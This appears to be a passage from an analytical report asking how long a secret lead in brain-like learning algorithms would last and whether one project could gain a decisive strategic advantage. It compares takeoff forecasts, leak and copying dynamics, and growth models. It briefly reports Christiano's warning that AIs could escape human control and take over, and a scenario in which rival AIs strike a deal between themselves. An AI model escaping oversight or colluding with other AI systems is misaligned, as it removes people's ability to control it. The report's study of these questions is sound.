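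Byrnes may be more right about research whose results are harder to check, where models seem more inclined to reuse existing ideas than to come up with new ones. Finding a new learning algorithm is probably more like that kind of research than like proving a theorem. A mathematician can state VP ≠ VNP exactly and have a computer check the proof, but nobody can say in advance what the learning algorithm should look like.

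Because training would need little computing power, a company could make up for some of this by running many tests. If a full test takes two weeks on ten chips, a company that set aside 100,000 chips could run 10,000 tests at once, or about 260,000 a year. If early versions needed a hundred times as much computing power, it could still run 2,600 a year. Mediocre judgement about which ideas to try matters less when a company can test so many, though the right idea still has to be among them.

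Reusing old ideas might even be enough to find the algorithm. Merton pointed out that scientists have often published discoveries that went unnoticed until someone made them again. Much of the algorithm could be in a forgotten 1990s paper that nobody tested properly. A model trained on a vast number of papers and able to test thousands of them would be very good at finding it.

AI therefore seems likely to shorten some gaps far more than others. Models with similar habits will suggest similar ideas, so if the algorithm is close to existing work, several companies may find it within weeks of one another. If it depends on a strange idea that models rarely suggest, the companies may all miss it, and a person who had that idea could stay ahead for years. The mathematics results make nearly simultaneous discovery look more likely than it did a year ago.

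### Who is looking

Byrnes thinks progress towards brain-like AI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project is one of the most open efforts, and anyone can download its software. It builds on his theory that each small column of the cortex learns its own models of objects. The company VERSES has worked on learning methods based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains act to reduce surprise.

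Others care more about learning efficiently than about copying the brain. Keen Technologies, which the game programmer John Carmack founded in 2022, has worked with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton on programs that learn continuously from experience. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of machine reasoning, co-founded Ndea to build systems that learn from a few examples by searching for short programs. Flapping Airplanes, the start-up that Sequoia backs, also belongs to this group.

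Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He took human learning as proof that a machine could do better. He said he had opinions about how, but that this was one of the ideas researchers no longer discuss freely. Some of the search is therefore private, and someone who finds the algorithm might not know that someone else already had.

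Nobody can reliably count the people looking for the algorithm from how they describe their work. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, almost everyone Byrnes can think of who is doing this research describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as making AI more controllable, robust or interpretable. Neuroscientists who want to understand the cortex may also be looking for the algorithm without any interest in building it.

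The distribution of talent among the groups matters as well as the number of groups. If 50 groups had equal chances and one succeeded, the other 49 would together go on searching almost as fast as all 50 had. If the first discoverer had accounted for half of the field's chance of success, the others would need, on average, twice as long as the full field would have. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually repeat even a genius's discoveries, but that this would take a considerable number of less gifted people. If different groups each found and published a part of the algorithm, the field could still put the whole together fairly quickly.

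The second discoverer probably won't know that someone else has already found the algorithm. *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1970) shows that scientists have raced to claim their discoveries since at least Newton's time, so a university group would be tempted to publish at once, which would give everyone the algorithm. A company might keep it secret. The original holder would then have one new rival and might not find out for months.

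The number of people looking for the algorithm could also rise quickly. The groups named here are small compared with the frontier laboratories, where most researchers are working on language models. If one laboratory with several thousand employees moved a tenth of them to brain-like learning, the total number of people looking might double within a few weeks.

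## How long a lead do the different views of takeoff require?

If somebody else will probably find the algorithm within a few months or years, the holder has to reach its aim before then. If that aim is a decisive strategic advantage, the time it needs depends mostly on how long takeoff lasts, which forecasts put at anywhere from less than a week to decades. Most of these forecasts measure takeoff from the point when AI reaches roughly human ability or can do all of an AI company's research, so the lead also has to cover the time it takes to build that first system.

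### Takeoff compared with the usual lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether two projects go through takeoff at the same time depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, because the runner-up in a technology race is rarely that close behind. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

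His six historical races give a rough idea of the odds. All six lags were longer than two weeks, four were longer than six months, three were longer than a year, and two were longer than two years. None came close to ten years. Lags in AI are shorter. In October 2026 the top American companies were two to three months apart on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted about five months. With gaps like those, the leader would finish takeoff before a rival began it only if takeoff took a few months at most.

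The leader may not have to finish first, though. Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff with a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, its ability then doubles at regular intervals, and a rival on the same path a fixed time behind is always weaker by the same factor. Suppose the leader must be K times as capable as its rival to dominate it. Then

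required lead = time to build the first system + doubling time × log₂ K

If ability doubles every month and a 64-fold advantage is enough, the leader needs six months on top of its building time, however long the whole takeoff lasts. Nobody has a unit for measuring ability like this, but the formula shows that the different views disagree mainly about the doubling time. They barely address K, the size of the advantage needed.

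### Days, or a single training run

Yudkowsky's early picture of takeoff was among the fastest. *Foom & Doom 1* summarises it as a small team building a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. By Byrnes's account, Yudkowsky considered human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so. An AI that could do AI research would therefore soon do it far better than the people who built it, and each improvement would help it find the next.

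At that speed, secrecy hardly matters once the system has started to improve itself. If its ability doubled every six hours, a thief who got a copy running a day later would be behind by a factor of 16. The holder would only have to keep the secret until it had built the system, which could still take years.

Byrnes expects takeoff to be nearly as fast, but his argument doesn't rely on self-improvement. He thinks recalcitrance will stay low from the first impressive result to superintelligence. He expects getting from one to the other to require at most 30 person-years of research, which would take zero to two years. At the low end, a system becomes clearly relevant to general intelligence and then superintelligent during a single training run, perhaps within the same week.

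The system wouldn't know everything at that point. If someone asked it about cryptocurrency, it might need a day to read about the subject and try out the code. But Byrnes thinks that in that day it would get through what would take a human months or years of study, and would end up understanding the subject better than any human expert.

In the single-run case, a rival that starts the same run three weeks behind the leader also reaches superintelligence three weeks behind. If the leader's system does a year's worth of study in a day, it has done about 20 years' worth by then. Whether that is enough to dominate anyone depends partly on how much the system can do before it needs new chips and factories.

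Critics who expect a smoother takeoff point out that developers can add chips, speed or copies to a weak system too. They would use these easy gains early to make up for the system's weaknesses, so no big jump would be left at human level. Byrnes answers that progress can be smooth only if some obstacle slows it down, and he can't think of one that would allow impressive results but hold back superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. If developers did get stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

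Failing to imagine an obstacle isn't strong evidence that none exists. If the first versions are crude and need huge clusters, as Greenblatt suggests, researchers could spend years making them efficient. Byrnes's two-year limit is best read as a consequence of his theory of the brain, so someone who doubts the theory has no reason to accept the limit.

Byrnes has a better argument against the idea that earlier, weaker systems would protect the world. Even if mediocre general AI spreads everywhere and companies use it for five years, he argues, the first superintelligence can still outbid or overpower all of it. If progress comes in three or five steps instead of two, he thinks at least one will be big enough to give whoever takes it first an enormous advantage. On this view, the lead that matters is the one at the biggest step, and a company that was years ahead earlier could lose everything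 by reaching that step a month late.

He thinks a group would need excellent secrecy and a large lead to do safety work, and could then use up that lead on careful, gradual testing. He expects this to slow takeoff by months at best, which puts an upper limit on how much safety work a lead could realistically allow, but he doesn't say how much would be enough.

### A software intelligence explosion

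Many other researchers expect a fast takeoff from language models. They think AI software will get harder to improve, but AI will do so much of the research that progress will speed up anyway. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most detailed public estimate of this software intelligence explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so it can do 900 times as much mental work. The company gets no more chips, but the better software it develops provides still more research labour.

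Three numbers largely determine the result:

| Parameter | Range they use | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | How fast software progress becomes when AI takes over the research |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Whether progress then accelerates (r above 1) or slows (r below 1) |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | How much improvement is possible at all |

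Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling in quality every three months. An eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. The length of each later doubling is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is a number that is lower when extra researchers get in one another's way. They also lower r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Progress in this middle case therefore starts very fast, accelerates only for a while and then slows down. With an r of 3.6, it accelerates for 72% of the way.

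Across many draws of values from these ranges, AI made at least three years of progress within one year in about 60% of cases, and at least ten years of progress in about 20%. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the figures were 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means what AI gained in a typical recent year from better software and more chips together.

They didn't estimate a required lead, but one can infer it. If a decisive advantage means being ahead by three years of ordinary progress, a company that automates its research a year before its nearest rival has roughly a 60% chance of being that far ahead when the rival does the same. With a four-month head start, the chance is 40%. If a decisive advantage means being ahead by ten years of progress, the chances fall to 20% and 10%.

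A lead worth three years of progress may matter much more above human level than below it. It took about three years to get from ChatGPT to o3, and a company that had o3 to itself in 2022 would have become very rich but couldn't have conquered anything. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that six years of progress would turn 30,000 AI researchers as good as top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

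The inputs are guesses. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden used a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of the speed-up, their answers came to 14. The distance to the limits of software is even less certain, and it's hard to see what evidence would rule out a limit at 20 factors of ten instead of 16. Drawing thousands of random values from a guessed range gives a precise percentage but doesn't make the range any more certain.

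Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would last for more than one factor of ten, which is worth about a year of recent progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, hardly any lead would be long enough to matter.

The model also leaves out radical new approaches, and efficient general learning would be one. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, and estimate that human learning is about 10,000 times more efficient. They equate each factor of ten with a year of recent progress, so a company that found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's would gain about four years of progress at once. The 60% and 20% therefore probably understate how far ahead the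 discoverer could get. But that advantage lasts only as long as the secret, because a rival that learns the algorithm makes the same gain.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a takeoff that lasts about a year. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. To get this length, the forecasters estimated how long each step would take the company's human staff without AI help, then divided by the speed-up from AI. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives an example from memory in which a step that would take people three years takes about seven months because AI makes the work five times faster.

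China steals OpenBrain's model early on and stays only a few months behind. In both of the scenario's endings, the two countries' AIs make a deal, so neither side simply overpowers the other. The forecasters apparently didn't think a few months' lead in a one-year takeoff would decide who ruled the world.

In the more hopeful ending, the company spends its few months on a safer design, which works, though the company can't be sure of that. Lifland said the team tried for some time to write an ending in which the company could take longer than two or three months, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. They thought a leader might plausibly get two or three months for safety work, and they considered that uncomfortably short.

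The team has since revised its forecasts several times. Some revisions concern how long takeoff will last and others concern when it will start. The two are easy to confuse, but only the length directly affects the required lead.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, made the main revision of the length in its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). The new model puts more weight on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. AI improves its own taste, which makes its experiments more valuable, but new ideas also get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, the second effect is stronger, so if only taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

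After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and 60% within three years. In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but recorded months earlier, he gave a median of two years and a 20% chance of more than about ten. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said in December that he didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's. Their revisions lengthened the lead a company would need and shortened the lead they expected it to have.

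The 2026 revisions were mostly about dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

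An earlier start may also mean a shorter takeoff. In the December model, doublings sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where AI automated coding to a superhuman standard in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real. He thinks a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would be available by then.

### Rivals that stay close behind

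Paul Christiano expects AI to change the world gradually enough for many others to keep up with the leader. His best-known prediction is that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The argument is that people will use weaker AI wherever it is profitable. By the time one project has a very powerful system, its rivals will have systems that are almost as good, and the economy and the armed forces will widely use slightly older ones. The leader will therefore have to beat a world far better prepared than today's.

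A secret makes less difference in such a world, because everyone is already improving. Christiano's objection that a small group can't out-research everybody else combined applies mainly to companies. He has conceded that a major power could pull ahead, though he doesn't expect a company to.

A made-up example shows why size matters so much. Suppose the leader's economy doubles every year while everyone else's doubles every four. A state that starts with a quarter of world output would match the rest of the world combined after about two years:

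log₂ 3 ÷ (1 − 1/4) ≈ 2.1 years

A company that starts with a thousandth of world output would need about 13 years to match the output of the rest of the world. Throughout those years, it would have to keep others from learning what it was doing, buying its products to copy them, or uniting to stop it. Matching the world's output is neither necessary nor sufficient for military domination, but a company that needs 13 years to do it can't rely on a short-lived secret.

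A continuous takeoff can still be fast in calendar time, and Christiano's forecasts have become much more urgent since he first argued for one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. His warning is about AIs escaping human control. The companies could all lose control of their systems even if none of them could outrun the others.

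### Thirty years of the industrial era

Kokotajlo had tried in 2019 to show that one project could win even in Christiano's world. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then claimed that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Speeding up 30 years gives the lead a project would need:

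30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years

30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years, or about four months

He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He later corrected his account of how a lead changes as progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo also made an arithmetic mistake. He wrote that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be like 5 to 50 years. Six months is therefore equivalent to 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

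The bigger question is whether a 30-year lead would have been decisive. Kokotajlo imagines the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910, and guesses that Germany would have had about a 90% chance of winning. He says he is not a historian, and nobody seems to have tested his claim systematically.

Individual battles support this claim. In March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in an afternoon, while most of their shot bounced off its armor. In 1991 an American-led army with modern sensors and tanks drove Iraq's army, which had mostly older Soviet-designed equipment, out of Kuwait in only 100 hours of ground fighting.

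Controlling a country is much harder than winning a battle. American troops took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, then spent most of the next eight years fighting insurgents. A poorer country can also buy good weapons. Ethiopia had hardly any industry when it defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, but it had imported large numbers of modern rifles. Kokotajlo also cites Europe's colonial conquests, but many of those wars were between industrial and non-industrial societies, so they are weak evidence about a gap of only 30 years.

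The American monopoly on atomic bombs is the closest thing to a test of a secret technical lead. In May 1949, three months before the first Soviet test, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the country surrender. In the committee's judgement, the United States still didn't have enough bombs for its lead to be decisive after nearly four years.

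The main weakness in the comparison is that Germany in 1939 would have taken its tanks, factories and trained pilots back to 1910, while a project with 30 years' worth of extra knowledge still has to build the machines. The claim is plausible if the leader has had time to build them, but 0.3 to 3 years looks too short for a project that starts with little more than an algorithm. If the real figure is 60 years rather than 30, the project needs a lead of 0.6 to 6 years.

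### The lead each view implies

The table shows how long takeoff lasts on each view and the lead a project would need for a decisive strategic advantage. "Own" marks a figure given by the view's proponents, and "inferred" marks one that this report worked out from their other claims. The holder has to add the time needed to build its first system to these figures, except to Byrnes's two years, which already include most of that work.

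| View | Length of takeoff | Required lead |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's early view | Days to months (own, as Byrnes summarises it) | Days to months at most (inferred) |
| Byrnes | 0 to 2 years (own) | Weeks if one training run is enough, otherwise up to 2 years (inferred) |
| Bostrom's example | 1 year (own) | 6 months (own) |
| Davidson and Houlden | 3 or more years of progress within a year, 60% likely (own) | 4 to 12 months for a 40 to 60% chance, if 3 years of progress is decisive (inferred) |
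| *AI 2027* | About 1 year (own) | More than a few months, up to a year (inferred) |
| Lifland's later median | 2 years (own) | Up to 2 years (inferred) |
| Christiano's continuous takeoff | World output doubles in 4 years before it first doubles in 1 (own) | About 2 years for a large state and 13 for a company (inferred from the made-up example) |
| Kokotajlo's conversion | 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution (Christiano's slogan) | 0.3 to 3 years (own) |

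No project has ever gained a decisive advantage over the whole world. These people can use evidence from past models to argue about how fast AI will improve, but they have no such evidence about how much better a system has to be before its owner can't lose. The project with the lead won't know either, so it could act too early, or wait for a bigger advantage while a rival catches up.

That ignorance matters much less if takeoff is fast. If the leader turns out to need an advantage 1,000 times larger than it expected, it needs about ten more doublings. It would have to stay ahead for less than four more months if each doubling takes 11 days, but for another ten years if each takes a year.

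## Does a lead grow or shrink when progress speeds up?

A faster takeoff shortens the lead that a project with a secret needs. But if everyone's research speeds up, rivals also need less time to catch up, so the project's actual lead may shrink too.

### Projects that hoard ideas

In 2019, Kokotajlo used a toy model to respond to the objection that one project can't out-research everybody else combined. In the model, several projects look for ideas, and a project that finds one can share it with everyone or hoard it. Each project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones.

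In this model, the leader can extend its lead without inventing more than all its rivals combined. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 30 private ones, and each of 50 rivals has 10. The rivals have 500 private ideas between them, but each can use only 1,010 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,030. The leader therefore finds new ideas slightly faster than any single rival, and its lead in private ideas grows.

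Kokotajlo thought a project could keep this up for years. Even if AI progress were 10 to 100 times faster, he expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because the secrets would still belong to people working in ordinary companies. He also didn't expect investors to become much less patient, and pointed out that DeepMind was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

Christiano objected that if AI were making the whole economy boom, a project that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with projects that sold something. Kokotajlo acknowledged that this was a strong objection, and suggested that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. The objection matters less for an algorithm that trains on ten chips, since its holder needs little money.

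### What he had confused

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead counted in hoarded ideas with a lead counted in calendar time. If a rival gains 10 ideas a year, a hoard of 30 puts the leader three years ahead. If the rival gains 100 a year, the same hoard is worth about four months:

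30 ÷ 10 = 3 years

30 ÷ 100 = 0.3 years

The leader would need 300 hoarded ideas to be three years ahead at the faster pace. Many readers had criticized this part of the original argument, but as far as Kokotajlo could tell, none had noticed the mistake.

He explains the difference with two identical cars speeding up on a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. The same happens if every project keeps everything it finds secret. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year and the leader is one year ahead, with 200 ideas to its rival's 100. Three years later, the leader has 1,600 ideas and the rival has 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the lead is still one year.

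But most projects rely heavily on what others publish. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets 90% from public research. He compares public research to a strong wind that pushes two cars, the leader and its rival, equally. The leader's distance from its rival then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

In a made-up example, the leader starts with 30 hoarded ideas and the rival with none. The rival gains only public ideas, at a rate that starts at 10 a year and doubles every year until it reaches 100 a year. By then the rival has gained about 130 ideas. The leader has gained the same 130, plus any it found and hoarded itself.

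| Share of its new ideas the leader finds itself | Its hoard at the end | Its lead at 100 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | About 4 months |
| 10% | 44 | About 5 months |
| 30% | 86 | About 10 months |
| 67.5% | 300 | 3 years |

A leader that wants to stay three years ahead therefore has to find about two-thirds of its new ideas itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. In this example, such a company ends up ten months ahead, so his guess is right only if a ten-month lead is enough at that speed.

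One reader asked whether the ability to win might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and called his model a bit janky. His conversion from 30 years of the industrial era already works this way, because a required lead that shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress is a fixed number of ideas. Thirty years at 10 ideas a year is 300 ideas, which take three years at 100 a year. By this measure, the speed-up doesn't harm the leader, because a company with 86 hoarded ideas is closer to 300 than it was with 30, even though its lead has fallen from three years to ten months.

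But a simple count may also be misleading. Thirty extra ideas are a big advantage over a rival with 60 but a trivial one over a rival with 6,000. If the leader has to be several times as capable as its rival, its hoard must grow at least as fast as the public stock, and in a field where most progress is public it probably won't. Kokotajlo hoped somebody would find data on whether the lead needed for dominance has fallen as the pace of invention rose. Without that data, his correction still looks like a good reason to doubt that a hoard of ordinary improvements could win.

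### One large secret

Efficient general learning would be one large secret rather than many small ones. Suppose a company has 100 small secrets that leak independently, and each is equally likely to leak at any time and lasts a year on average. After a year the company has about 37 left, and very probably between 27 and 47. Suppose another company has a single secret, worth as much as all 100 together and just as likely to leak. After a year it has a 37% chance of still having its whole advantage and a 63% chance of having lost it. Both companies keep the same amount on average, but only the one with small secrets can watch its advantage shrink and plan around it.

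Faster public progress also reduces a lead less when the secret is a large advance. Rivals could publish ten times as many improvements to language models and still be unable to do what the secret algorithm does. They would catch up only if those improvements produced the same abilities in another way, or if the extra research led somebody to the algorithm.

A leak threatens the lead because a rival that learns the algorithm gets the whole gain in one step. If the rival needs three months to build its own system, the holder's lead lasts three more months.

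It has more left if it has used the secret to find others. Say that the algorithm lets the holder do research at ten times the ordinary speed, and that the secret lasts six months. By then the holder has made five years of progress and its rival half a year. If the rival now learns the algorithm, but none of the holder's later discoveries, it has to make up 4.5 years of progress at the new speed:

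4.5 ÷ 10 = 0.45 years

That is a little over five months, plus the time it takes to build a system. So six months of secrecy gives the holder roughly five more months of lead after the secret gets out. A thief who also copies the later discoveries can avoid nearly all of that delay.

A reader of Kokotajlo's correction suggested that a new line of research begins with a burst of easy discoveries. If so, the group with the lead would have the easiest ones to itself while its work stayed secret, though rivals would presumably find them just as easy to make later.

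### Growth that feeds on itself

A holder that loses its secret may still have become much richer. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether being richer could be enough to keep its lead. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work, because an economy could then use its output to make more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

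His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times output. Take two economies, one starting at size 2 and the other at size 1, and let k be 0.015. The larger one at first grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 1.5%. After 30 years their sizes are 20 and 1.8. After 33 years they are 200 and 2, so the larger economy has gone from twice the size of the smaller to about 100 times.

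Four months later the larger economy would be infinite, so the equation can only describe the years before some limit slows growth. The smaller economy follows the same path 33 years later, so the gap in size between them grows faster and faster while the lead in calendar time stays the same, as with the two cars.

Trade weakens the argument. Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, couldn't outgrow the other 75% if the rest traded among themselves and had the same technology. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would give America about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output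 to the rest of the world's, 25 to 75, by eight gives America 73%.) America and its allies together already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips alone runs through many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover how to do the missing steps. Davidson answers that the loss could be temporary. If a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms. Members of a winning bloc might worry that some of them would later do the same to the others, but a shared ideology or a strong government could hold them together.

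This kind of growth initially puts a small group with a secret algorithm at a disadvantage. If the group's output is a thousandth of everyone else's, its k must be more than a thousand times theirs for it to grow as fast as they do. The algorithm might give it that advantage, but only while the others don't have it.

Davidson thinks it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the only company with the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it, the company must double its own capital about once a month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company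 would have less than $2 trillion after nine months.

### Can rivals copy as fast as the leader invents?

The objection that worried Davidson most was that followers can copy discoveries the leader has to make itself, as Japan and China did with Western technology in the twentieth century. He concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

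Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments beneath the essay. He argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, and that they wouldn't get faster just because somebody else's research had sped up. If China were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to work out how a new Chinese product was made and start making it themselves, and by then it would be obsolete.

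Davidson replied that someone copying an invention starts with clues the inventor didn't have, either the product itself or at least a public demonstration like the one OpenAI gave of o3. He saw no reason why AI that made inventing 100 times faster would speed up copying any less.

Kokotajlo had been imagining superintelligent AI in one country and unaided people in the others, whereas Davidson had assumed that the others would have powerful AI too. Kokotajlo then agreed that countries with equally good AI could copy almost 100 times faster, and Davidson accepted that AI six months behind might be too weak to copy in time. Davidson roughly estimated that a six-month lead in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter. He thought this was a bigger advantage than America had held over China in the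 past 70 years.

How fast a rival can copy the holder therefore depends mostly on how good the rival's own AI is. This makes a leak of the learning algorithm unusually damaging to the holder. Before the leak, rivals have to study the holder's products with whatever language models they have, but afterwards they can build systems that learn as well as the holder's and use them to copy everything else.

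Kokotajlo also expected leaks to become much rarer during takeoff, because once AIs do all the sensitive research, no human employee knows the latest secrets and a foreign agency can't place a human spy among the AIs in a data centre. He thought it would be fairly easy to stop the AIs from leaking, and that a rival with weaker AI would find it much harder to hack in. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted that they had ever been the main way technology spreads. He guessed that OpenAI had given away more by selling o1 and publishing material about it than it had lost to spies and hackers.

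Replacing the staff with AIs comes too late to protect the original discovery of efficient general learning, because the people who found the algorithm will still know it and can explain it to a rival. But the change could protect everything the AIs discover later. The holder would then be in the better of the two positions described above, in which a rival that learns the algorithm still has five months of progress to make up.

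A country would find it harder to avoid selling than a small team would. Davidson argues that AI labour is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's services abroad. Their systems might show German workers how to build new kinds of robots in German factories, and the robots and much of the know-how would then be in Germany. Kokotajlo expected plenty of such sales but didn't think they would save the followers. He pointed out that European colonists had also built factories and railways on other people's land, and that the companies with the best AI could keep it and sell the second best.

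Davidson and Kokotajlo eventually agreed on much, including that the leader could outgrow everyone else if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the software intelligence explosion petering out. Davidson added a note to his essay saying that a company's chances were better than he had first thought, because its AI would by then be far beyond human level and might build factories much faster, though he would still have bet against the company. Kokotajlo thought that even a country smaller than the United States could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

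The remaining disagreement was largely about factories. If software improves quickly and then stalls while robots take years to multiply, the followers have time to get equally good AI and copy the machines. Kokotajlo expected the software and robot stages to overlap, and thought the leader might use weapons or political manoeuvres to slow its rivals down. Neither of them had much evidence about how fast a superintelligence could build factories. The months of software progress look easier to predict, and a rival without the algorithm would clearly be at a serious disadvantage during them.

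### Simulating a leader and a follower

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from RAND, modelled the contest between growth and copying. He uses the title's phrase for a lead that feeds on itself, so that the gap in income keeps widening and the follower can't restore the balance in time by any means it has. His model tracks how far apart two blocs are in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. From then on, the gap in quality changes each year by

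λ × (gap in quality) + β × (gap in use)

The gaps are logarithms, so a constant gap means the leader stays better by the same factor. β measures how much a bloc learns by using AI on a large scale. λ is the net effect of copying, which closes the gap, and of using better AI to build still better AI, which widens it. If λ is −0.14 and nothing else affects the gap, the gap halves every five years. λ is zero for Kokotajlo's two cars if their speeds double at regular intervals, and the wind makes it negative.

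Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In about a fifth, the blocs tended back towards equality. When investment could respond quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but barely changed the share that tended towards equality. A longer lead therefore made the gap larger but had almost no effect on whether it grew.

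That depended mainly on λ, which Sytsma drew evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. About 2,500 of the runs should therefore have had a positive λ, and in 1,942 of those, or 78%, the leader became 100 times as rich. The leader did so in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about 5%. So the overall figure of one half mostly reflects the range of λ he chose.

He set the top of that range using estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress. He then assumed that half of the extra progress would improve the quality of AI in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying. The second assumption is a guess about the question Davidson and Kokotajlo were arguing over, so it can't settle their disagreement.

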